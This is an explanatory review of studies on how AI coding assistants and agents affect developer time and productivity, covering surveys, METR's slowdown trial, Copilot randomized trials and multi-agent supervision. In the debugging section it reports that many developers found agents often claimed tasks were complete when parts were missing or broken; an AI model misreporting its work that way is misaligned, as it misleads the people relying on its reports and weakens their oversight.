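Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional developers whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when they used an AI assistant. The developers answered in October 2024 and again in April 2025, on a scale from 1 (much less time) to 5 (much more), where 3 meant about the same. These are the average ratings of the 88 people who rated every task both times:

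| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

The ratings are impressions, and developers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which tasks took 19% more time with AI, although the developers believed it had saved them time. But the slowdown was smaller on tasks where they had expected AI to save more time, and there was none on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most. The order of the tasks in the table is therefore probably more reliable than the size of the ratings.

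The time saving is clearest for writing code. In April 2025, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time on it, and 2% said they spent more. Many mentioned boilerplate, standard code that differs little between projects, such as the lines that read a form's fields and store them. Others mentioned small functions and repetitive structures. Some also saved time by using AI instead of a search engine to look up how a command works, which none of the six tasks covers.

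AI also seems to help with languages and libraries that a developer doesn't know well. In METR's trial, the slowdown was smaller on tasks where developers had less experience or needed to look up more documentation. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence because the groups were small. One developer, working for the first time with Git hooks (small programs that run automatically at points such as a commit), estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

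Quispe and Xu studied unfamiliar languages on a much larger scale. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers over 28 months and dated each one's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that named Claude as co-author. Developers who adopted it later served as the comparison group until they adopted it themselves. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. Of these, 1.2 were languages the developer had not used earlier in the data, about four times the usual number.

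Part of the increase in the number of languages could come from the method, because the commit that marks adoption may itself add a language to the count. Quispe and Xu excluded that commit's language, and the increase remained. When they excluded every commit that Claude had co-authored, about two-thirds of the increase remained. Developers who had worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience.

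The study can't show that Claude Code caused the change. A Python programmer who decides to build an iPhone app may install Claude Code to help build it, so the new tool and the new language appear in the same month. The data show which languages developers published code in, but not how long the work took or how well they knew the language. Still, an increase this large suggests that agents make many projects practical that developers would not otherwise have started.

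AI tools are least helpful for changes deep in a large project that the developer already knows well. The developers in METR's trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. AI tools slowed them down more on tasks they had more experience with. One developer said of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Developers also described rules that they knew but had never written down, such as keeping a strange-looking line so that the program could still read old data.

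Other research points to the same problem. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises observations of 19 developers using Cursor. Some tried to delegate a whole task, while others worked through it with the agent in steps. The main barrier was that the agent lacked this kind of unwritten knowledge. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on large commercial systems usually gave agents only small, clearly defined tasks that an agent could finish within about a minute. One developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on a prototype. The study didn't set out to measure how common each practice was.

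The evidence that developers like to delegate tests and documentation to AI is stronger than the evidence that this saves them time. Vella and Blincoe cite a survey in which developers rated these as their least enjoyable tasks and the ones they were most likely to give to AI. In their own study, participants reported spending less time on testing than they would without AI, but the saving seemed to shrink over the six months. That change could be due to chance, or, since the questionnaire didn't define "testing", it could mean that AI wrote more of the tests while people spent longer testing AI-written code.

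Ratings for debugging stayed close to the midpoint in both questionnaires. Participants described pasting in an error message and getting a useful explanation of the likely cause, but they also had to find faults in the AI's code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with agents, 41% said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Some developers may therefore spend the time they save on their own bugs looking for bugs in the agent's code.

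### What developers do during a session

How much checking a suggestion needs depends partly on whether the developer already knows what the code should look like. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke and colleagues distinguished two ways of using the original Copilot. In acceleration, the developer knows the next step and uses Copilot to get there faster. In exploration, the developer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to look for options.

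When the developer on the invoice team is about to write the comparison between the due date and today's date, and Copilot suggests the expected line, they can accept it after a glance. When the same developer has to turn an invoice into a PDF for the first time, Copilot might offer three solutions that use three different libraries, and the developer has to work out what each one does before choosing. Barke and colleagues suggest that during acceleration, a tool should avoid interrupting the developer by offering only short suggestions with a high chance of being right. During exploration, they suggest, it should make alternatives easier to compare and test.

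In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured how long such activities take. They had 21 programmers complete coding tasks with Copilot, then review their sessions and label what they were doing at each point. The labels included checking a suggestion, writing a prompt, thinking about new code and looking up documentation.

How participants spent their time varied greatly by task. According to the supplement to *Reading Between the Lines*, those who wrote boilerplate spent 56% of their time checking suggestions and writing prompts. Those who transformed a data set spent 21% thinking about new code and 16% looking up documentation. Checking suggestions was among the three most time-consuming activities in all but two of the tasks, so even the routine code that Copilot handles best left programmers with a lot to read. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, though,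 so the study doesn't show whether checking the boilerplate took more or less time than typing it would have.

METR's trial does have that comparison, because developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to record their screens and labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. They then excluded broken recordings, tasks where a developer used AI when it wasn't allowed, and recordings whose length didn't match the developer's reported time. This left 84 hours of video from 74 tasks.

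When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a smaller share reading and searching for information. They also had to write prompts, review and clean up the AI's output (about 9% of their time), and wait for it (about 4%). On a two-hour task, roughly the average in the trial, that is about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting.

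The share of time with no visible activity on the screen also rose somewhat. The recordings don't show why, but one developer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked, so the 4% may not include all the time spent waiting. Few developers saw waiting as a serious problem, and one said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

Developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time coding, but not necessarily fewer minutes, because their tasks took longer. For example, 30% of a 100-minute task and 25% of a 120-minute task both come to 30 minutes. The breakdown shows that prompting, waiting and reviewing took up part of any time saved, but it can't fully explain the slowdown.

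### From writing code to supervising it

To see whether developers' work was shifting from writing code to checking it, Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation, and testing, debugging and reviewing as verification. They then subtracted each person's average creation rating from their average verification rating. The mean difference rose from 0.26 in October 2024 to 0.53 in April 2025, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.006).

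Participants still reported that AI saved them time on both creation and verification, but much less on verification, which they rated 2.92 on average in April 2025, slightly below the midpoint. Neither group's rating changed clearly on its own, and only a fifth of the participants moved towards both less creation and more verification.

Vella and Blincoe suspect the usual task names don't cover much of the new work. A developer who reads a suggestion in the middle of a line and rejects it probably doesn't think of this as code review. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. It includes deciding what to put in a prompt, which happens before there is any code to review. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

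The new category comes from participants' written answers, and nobody measured how many hours it takes. The sample included only people still using AI assistants, many of them in New Zealand. They most often used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, so the shift towards supervision had begun before agents were widely used.

Agents seem to have taken this shift further. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers in March 2026 adding features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines. All used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in sessions of up to two hours and 15 minutes. On average, they spent about 19% of the session watching the agent read files, edit code and run commands. The four who both passed many tests and explained their solutions well spent 25% of their time watching the agent and only 1.5% looking at the code.

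That 19% is far more than the 4% of time spent waiting in METR's recordings, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the developers in METR's trial knew their projects well, used different tools and didn't use AI on every task where they could. Watching an agent may be useful supervision if the developer notices mistakes early. But it didn't guarantee fast progress, since one developer who spent 38% of the session watching passed only 31 of the 136 tests.

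Another developer checked very little and passed 112 tests, but could not explain the solution afterwards, saying they "didn't really look at any files". They asked the agent to check its own work in nearly 30% of their prompts. The study had only ten participants, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found agents helpful overall; 83% reported a lower workload and 72% reported less mental effort. But 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents, and 57% of not knowing whether the output was correct and complete.

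One reason is that agents write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an estimate that agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, an agent would write a 600-line change in three or four minutes, and a developer would need 15 to 30 minutes to read it. The developer can save that time by not reading the code closely, but is then more likely to miss faults that tests don't catch.

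### Running several agents at once

Instead of waiting for an agent to finish, a developer can start another one on a different task. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who often worked this way, half of them research interns. The participants estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several AI sessions at once, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Three sessions at a time was most common. The researchers looked for experienced users of parallel sessions, so these shares are weak evidence about developers in general.

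While one session was running, the interviewees usually started another to fill the wait, which can leave them with little free time. One interviewee who ran five or six agents at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

All 14 described extra work coordinating and monitoring their agents. Suppose the invoice team has one agent changing the colour of overdue invoices and another changing the reminder emails. Both may edit `is_overdue`, and someone then has to combine two conflicting versions. To avoid this, 11 of the 14 divided the work so that the agents would not edit the same code. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.

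Developers also lose track of what their agents are doing. Some forgot what they had told an agent to do, or discovered much later that it had stopped to ask a question. Seven kept written logs of each session's decisions and results, partly for themselves and partly as input for the next session.

Long and colleagues built a tool for supervising several coding agents. It points out tasks that are likely to conflict, records what each agent does and shows which ones need attention. In a test, 16 developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool than without it, and supervised one more agent at the busiest moment. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. The test compared two ways of supervising several agents, so it didn't measure how much faster several agents are than one.

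METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on that question from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff members produced in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results without AI. It then compared this estimate with the time the staff member spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

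Each period counted only once, however many agents the developer was using. If one agent does work in a ten-minute period that would take a human an hour, the estimated saving is 83%. If a second agent does another hour's worth in the same period, the estimated saving rises to 92%, because ten minutes of the developer's time replaces two hours of work.

The seven people's estimated time savings ranged from about 33% to 92%. The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at a time on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR thinks running more agents may have contributed, but seven people are too few to separate this from differences in skill or in the tasks. METR also treats the estimates as a rough upper limit on the real gain, partly because the language model usually gave longer estimates than people did of how long a task would take a human.

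Epoch AI used a similar method on the Codex agent's public repository. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's merged changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Some of these changes may have taken several days to make, so the result doesn't prove that anyone did that much work in one day.

Some of the saved time goes into work that developers would otherwise have skipped. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done otherwise. When one METR staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests, work they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated human time. An agent that builds a convenient internal tool in ten minutes may appear to save a day, even though nobody would have spent a day building it. Such work can be useful, but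 METR expects it to be less valuable on average.

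## How much faster were developers in the first randomized trials?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran several experiments that randomly assigned developers to work with or without an AI tool. In the best-known one, freelancers with GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server in 56% less time than freelancers without it. Later trials with company employees found smaller and less certain gains. All of these trials tested code completion, chat or a simple prompt box, not agents, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But the 56% figure still circulates widely, and Michels and colleagues found that it was the most repeated productivity figure in the literature they reviewed for August 2026.

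### Why chance should decide who gets the tool

Developers who use Copilot probably differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups may not isolate the tool's effect. Early users may be more curious, newer to the company or busy with the kind of code that Copilot handles well, and any of these could affect how much they produce with or without it.

Opinions are just as hard to interpret. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 228 engineers at Microsoft. Of those who had used Copilot for at least a couple of weeks, 86% thought AI coding tools were useful in their job, compared with 44% of the rest. Using Copilot may have improved engineers' opinions of these tools, but those who found it useless would also have stopped using it.

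When researchers randomly assign some developers to use the tool, any other differences between the groups are due to chance, even in traits nobody measured. Chance matters less as the groups get larger, and researchers can calculate how big a difference it could plausibly produce.

### A small web server in less than half the time

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 programmers through the freelancing website Upwork in May and June 2022. They randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot, which then ran on Codex (2021), and 50 to work without it. Participants had six years of coding experience on average, and most came from India and Pakistan. Both groups could search the web.

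The task was to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. HTTP is the set of rules browsers follow to request web pages. The program received a request as text and had to return the right file or error code, such as 404 for a missing file. It did not have to handle a real network connection. Participants could see the 12 tests but not change them. They were timed from when they received their copy of the starting code until a version passed every test.

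In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89% less time. Peng and colleagues describe the Copilot group as "55.8% faster", but that figure is the reduction in time per task, which is equivalent to completing 126% more tasks in the same number of hours.

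The task suited Copilot unusually well. Many programmers have posted such exercises on GitHub, so Codex (2021) had probably trained on similar code. Participants also had no large project to understand and no reviewer to satisfy. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour but $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, so they had little reason to do more than pass the tests. Peng and colleagues did not examine the code's quality.

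The averages also leave out the 10 people with Copilot and 15 without it who did not finish. Copilot may have affected who finished, so the two groups of finishers may be less comparable than the groups originally assigned at random. If the slowest people without Copilot gave up, the true time saving was larger than 55.8%.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. Automatic tests and timestamps left them little room to influence the measurements, but they chose the task. Other companies also reported large time savings on set tasks. Michels and colleagues cite a McKinsey experiment on more than 40 of its own developers that found similar savings, and Butler and colleagues cite a gain of 42% at ANZ Bank.

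Participants' own estimates were less informative. Those who had used Copilot estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, and so did those who had worked without it and had only watched a one-minute video about it.

### A longer task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started from the web-server task and looked for something closer to everyday work at Google. In June and July 2024, they gave 96 of the company's engineers an unfinished change with ten files and 474 lines of code to turn into a service that recorded messages from a made-up product. The engineers had to navigate unfamiliar code, edit it, write new code and update the tests until they all passed.

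Forty-eight engineers were randomly assigned to use three AI features in Google's code editor: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a box for requesting a change in plain words. The other 48 switched these features off.

On average, the engineers took 96 minutes with AI and 114 minutes without it, a 16% reduction. Paradis and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times, so a drop from 200 minutes to 100 counted the same as a drop from 60 to 30. The difference was statistically significant in this simple comparison (p = 0.038).

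Their best estimate also accounts for the engineers' seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI tools. It gives a coefficient of −0.24 for AI on the logarithmic scale. Since e^−0.24 is about 0.79, the task took about 21% less time with AI. The 95% interval, from −0.51 to 0.03, corresponds to anything from 40% less time to 3% more. The result is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.086), although the abstract says AI "significantly shortened" the task.

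The adjustment matters because, by chance, 44% of the engineers in the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the others. Engineers who coded that much took about 32% less time, whichever group they were in. When Paradis and colleagues did not adjust for coding hours and seniority, the estimated saving rose to 26%.

The researchers acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools. The result may also be biased because the AI features were already available throughout Google, so some engineers in the comparison group may have been slower without tools they were used to. Still, this task is better evidence about company work than the web server task is, and it makes a saving as large as 56% look unlikely for such work.

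### Three companies and 4,867 developers

A set task is still "an artificial setting", as the economist Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, instead analysed trials in which developers did their normal jobs for weeks or months. The companies ran the trials to help them decide whether to adopt Copilot:

- Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States, in September 2022. The others had to wait until April 2023.
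- Accenture, a technology services company, offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July to December 2023.
- An electronics manufacturer, which the researchers do not name, gave 3,054 developers access in the autumn of 2023. Everyone got it within about six weeks, but chance decided the order.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week. Many developers who could use Copilot did not try it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the comparison group got access soon afterwards. Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams, and more than 60% signed up.

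Comparing all developers who were offered the tool with all who were not preserves the random assignment. At Microsoft and Accenture combined, Cui and colleagues estimated that the offer raised pull requests by 4.66%, with a standard error of 3.56. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. A 95% interval, about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from 2% fewer pull requests to 12% more. A manager who only offers the tool might see an effect of this size, at least at first.

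To estimate the effect on people who actually used Copilot, the researchers in effect divided one difference by another:

effect of using Copilot = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using Copilot

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers offered Copilot completed 3.91% more pull requests than those who weren't. The estimated effect of using Copilot was 22.19%, which implies that the share of developers using it differed between the two groups by about 18 percentage points on average (3.91 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 22.2). The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on developers who ignored it. Dividing by such a small number also increased the uncertainty, raising the standard error from 3.83 to 22.02.

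For their main results, Cui and colleagues included later months and gave more weight to weeks with a larger gap in use. The table shows their estimates, with intervals and weights calculated from the standard errors:

| Company | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight in combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% | 64% |
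| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% | 100% |

The combined 95% confidence interval is 26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or 5.9% to 46.3%. The trials therefore support the claim that Copilot increased the number of pull requests, but the increase could have been small or very large. The total of 4,867 developers also makes the result seem more precise than it is. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft. The manufacturer employed 62% of the developers but contributed only 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because its teams differed in access to Copilot for just a few weeks.

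The three companies do very different work. Microsoft's developers mostly maintain the company's own products, while Accenture's often change a client's live system and have to pass several stages of review. Before the trials, Microsoft's developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week and Accenture's completed 0.13. Manufacturers like the third company often need software for chips and assembly lines. These differences could explain the different estimates, but the intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be the same at all three.

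### How much depends on the analysis

The researchers did not publish an analysis plan before the trials. The registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024, after all three had ended. The result depends on the method. Without the extra weight for weeks with a large gap between the groups' Copilot use, the combined estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is compatible with no effect. The weighting is reasonable because weeks in which both groups use Copilot provide little information about its effect, but a plan published in advance would have made the result more convincing.

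Earlier reports gave lower figures. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a preview of the work at Microsoft and Accenture, put the increase at 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture. DevClass' *GitHub research reports high Copilot satisfaction from enterprise devs* (2024) gives 8.69% for Accenture. It also includes the claim that Copilot made coding 55% faster, which probably comes from the experiment with freelancers.

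Accenture had also started a trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot reduced pull requests by an estimated 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of the main result because they lacked some data on who had used Copilot. Including it lowers the combined estimate to a 21.3% increase, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

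A difference-in-differences estimate, which does not rely on random assignment, showed an increase of only 6.2% overall, but 53% at Accenture, where the experimental estimate was 18%. Adopters differed from other developers. At Microsoft, for example, 82% of newer employees eventually adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving ones. However, the 6.2% lies just inside the interval from the experiments, so the two methods do not clearly disagree.

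### Does a pull request measure work?

A developer can double the number of pull requests by splitting each one in two. Cui and colleagues argue that the usual size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, which makes it reasonable to compare months. But Copilot could change how developers divide their work, and the researchers did not report how large the pull requests were. The count can also be badly distorted by automation. The highest figure for one developer in one week at Microsoft was 892, presumably because of an automated script.

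Results on other measures were mixed. Commits rose by 13.6%, though this could be due to chance. Builds, which turn code into a program that can run, rose by 38%. Developers may build more because they get more done, or because they accept suggestions and run them just to see whether they work. At Accenture, builds rose by 92% while the share that succeeded fell by 17%, which fits the second explanation. At Microsoft, the success rate hardly changed, and reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests.

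Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft, and the companies supplied the data. Peng and Demirer also worked on the freelancer trial, so the two studies are not fully independent. However, the researchers published the abandoned trial and the less favourable calculations, and the journal *Management Science* accepted *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* for publication.

### Three weeks of diaries at Microsoft

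Butler and colleagues followed their survey with a separate trial in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned engineers with little or no experience of Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to avoid AI coding tools. Participants described their work in short daily diaries, while Microsoft's systems recorded their pull requests, code changes and time spent on development.

Among engineers who received Copilot, average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and the average rating of the tools' usefulness rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly, and neither did any recorded measure of their work, including the number of pull requests and the amount of code.

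This is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect on output. The final comparison included only 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without it, and three weeks may be too short to learn a new tool. Engineers who could use AI did so on only 56% of the days they described. On other days, some had meetings or planning to do, or worked with languages that Copilot handled badly.

About a quarter of each group also broke the rules, either by never using AI when they were supposed to or by using it when they weren't. Butler and colleagues excluded these people from their final sample, whereas Cui and colleagues kept non-users in the analysis and corrected for them. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal. In Butler and colleagues' final sample, ten of the 35 engineers with Copilot were women, compared with three of the 29 without it, although the researchers had tried to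 balance the groups by gender.

In the detailed results, 84% of the 129 remarks that the researchers classified were positive, and one person could make several. The abstract describes this as 84% of participants reporting positive changes in how they worked. The negative remarks included "It slows me down and gets in the way." The trial shows that developers can become much more enthusiastic about a tool without a measurable change in their output.

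### Why the workplace figures are lower

Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons why their estimate is smaller than the one from the trial with freelancers. Copilot may help less with some real tasks than with writing a web server, and coding is only part of a developer's job, so developers may not use all the time they save to write more code.

Their 26% increase in pull requests and Google's 21% reduction in time aren't directly comparable, because the Google task consisted almost entirely of coding, while the number of pull requests depends on the whole working week. If coding took up the whole week, 21% less time per task would allow about 27% more pull requests. If the coding phase takes up 53% of the week, the share that a small group of developers estimated in a survey described earlier, 21% less coding time would free 11% of the week, enough for about 13% more pull requests. A 26%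 increase would then require about 39% less coding time, if the time for everything else per pull request stayed the same. Both possibilities fit within the wide intervals of the two studies.

Averaging all the research would not remove this problem. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomized trials. Nine of the 14 measured completion time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code.

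Workplace trials also differ in whether they found a clear gain. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that their results range from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase. In METR's 2025 trial, AI increased completion times.

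## Why did experienced developers take longer with AI in 2025, and does that still hold?

In a randomized trial by METR in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, though on average they believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The slowdown probably no longer holds for developers who use current agents. There is no reliable figure to replace it, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI when METR repeated the trial.

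### Real tasks and a coin flip

Earlier trials had used set tasks, such as the toy web server, or counted pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues instead timed developers on real tasks from large, well-known open-source projects they regularly contributed to. The developers had made an average of 1,500 commits to these projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

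Each developer listed bug reports, feature requests and other work they wanted to do anyway, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. Because the task was already fixed, a developer could not pick an easier one after seeing the result.

One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, where a function for splitting text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

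When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. METR gave them Cursor subscriptions and a short training session. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of these tasks and its chat in 48%, mostly with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial therefore partly tested an early interactive agent. When AI was forbidden, developers could not use AI code completion either, but they could still use search engines.

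Developers reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes after review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

### How METR arrived at 19%

On a simple comparison of averages, the tasks with AI took 34% more time. But judging by the developers' forecasts, those tasks happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

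log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. α and δ are numbers estimated from the data, and ε is the variation that the forecast doesn't explain. β is the average difference in log time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without it, given the same forecast. The estimate of β was about 0.174, and since e^0.174 is about 1.19, tasks took 19% more time with AI allowed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more.

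Self-reported times could be wrong, so METR also calculated the effect from the length of the screen recordings. For the same set of tasks, work with AI took 25% more time according to the recordings and 24% more according to the developers' reports. Another 27 tasks had not yet been reviewed, so the time needed for later changes was unknown. METR filled in the average, but also tried assuming an hour of changes for unreviewed tasks done with AI and none for those done without it, which put the overall increase at 23%. Reversing that assumption put it at 14%.

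### What people expected and believed

METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Nobody's average was close:

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
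| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers needed about 119 minutes with it, but afterwards they thought they had needed about 80.

The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

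Working with AI may also have felt faster because it was easier. One developer said it "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some may have been happy to work a little more slowly if the work was less tiring.

The gap is a good reason to be cautious about developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, including those in a survey METR (2026) published a year later.

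### Why AI cost these developers time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They call this evidence suggestive because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between groups of tasks.

Overoptimism helps explain why the slowdown was possible. Using AI was optional, so developers could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down. They kept using it, presumably because they thought it was helping.

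AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the results Cursor generated. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand. At an acceptance rate of 44%, each accepted result has to save about 1.3 times as much time as each rejected one wastes to offset the time wasted (56 ÷ 44 ≈ 1.3). All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% read every line. Reading and modifying the code took up about 9% of their time in the screen recordings described earlier.

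The developers knew their projects well, which left less for AI to improve. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. It could still help in parts of a project they knew less well, and Cursor surprised one developer by finding a useful test function in their own project.

The size and age of the projects, which were about ten years old on average, probably added to the slowdown. One developer found that the AI could not handle a large reorganisation of the code and "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another saw it edit unrelated parts of a very long file. The evidence for this factor comes mostly from remarks like these.

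Finally, AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects. One developer compared it to a new contributor who doesn't know where a change belongs. This factor overlaps with familiarity, since such knowledge comes from years on the same project.

### The maintainer of jsdom

One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. On weekends in March and April 2025, this developer spent about 31 hours on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI.

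Two of the tasks done with AI took far longer than estimated. Finding out why some tests ran slowly took more than four hours instead of half an hour, and writing a large batch of tests took more than four hours instead of one. Estimates for the tasks without AI were also often wrong, in both directions, and one repair took six minutes instead of 20. The maintainer therefore trusted the average over all the developers more than any single comparison.

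The agent's main fault was not following the project's conventions. Despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, it left out the bug report links that belonged at the top of each test and added too many comments. After several corrections to the prompt, it would write three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again. It also had trouble with web standards, the documents that specify how browsers must behave. The models tended to reproduce older versions from their training data instead of following the current text. In one case, a model kept adding a constant that the standard does not contain.

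The maintainer found some repetitive work more enjoyable with AI, but not faster. In hindsight, it seemed better to write detailed instructions for all nine tasks and run nine agents at once, so that it wouldn't matter if one got stuck for half an hour.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, but it compared 246 tasks, and developers worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between them largely cancel out. The small number matters more for whether the result applies to other developers. METR's interval accounts for chance within this trial, but not for what would happen with different developers, projects or tools.

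*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* adds this second kind of uncertainty. One trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the analysis relies mostly on estimates of that variation from collections of trials in medicine and economics. The estimated probability that AI slowed developers down on average across the settings such trials might cover was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Even the narrowest 95% interval for that average ran from about 29% less time with AI to 70% more. Medical trials may be a poor guide to how much the effects of coding tools vary. Still, the trial is much better evidence about these 16 developers than about developers in general.

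Another common objection is that the developers had too little practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used chat tools such as ChatGPT. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown whether or not developers had used Cursor before, and the slowdown did not shrink when they excluded each developer's first eight tasks with AI.

METR found that the one developer who seemed to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor took about 25% less time on tasks with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had more than 100 hours of experience but had misreported it. AI had slowed this developer down, and with both included, the saving disappeared. Two developers are too few to show how much long practice helps, but there is little sign that a few more weeks with Cursor would have changed the study's result.

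The projects' standards were also unusually high. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a change for these projects, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the style rules. Someone still had to complete these changes, even if they might have counted as finished in a prototype. Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to every kind of work and is compatible with large time savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

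AI might also have led developers to do more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when AI was allowed, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.16). But the slowdown was smaller among developers who thought AI had expanded their tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work had caused it.

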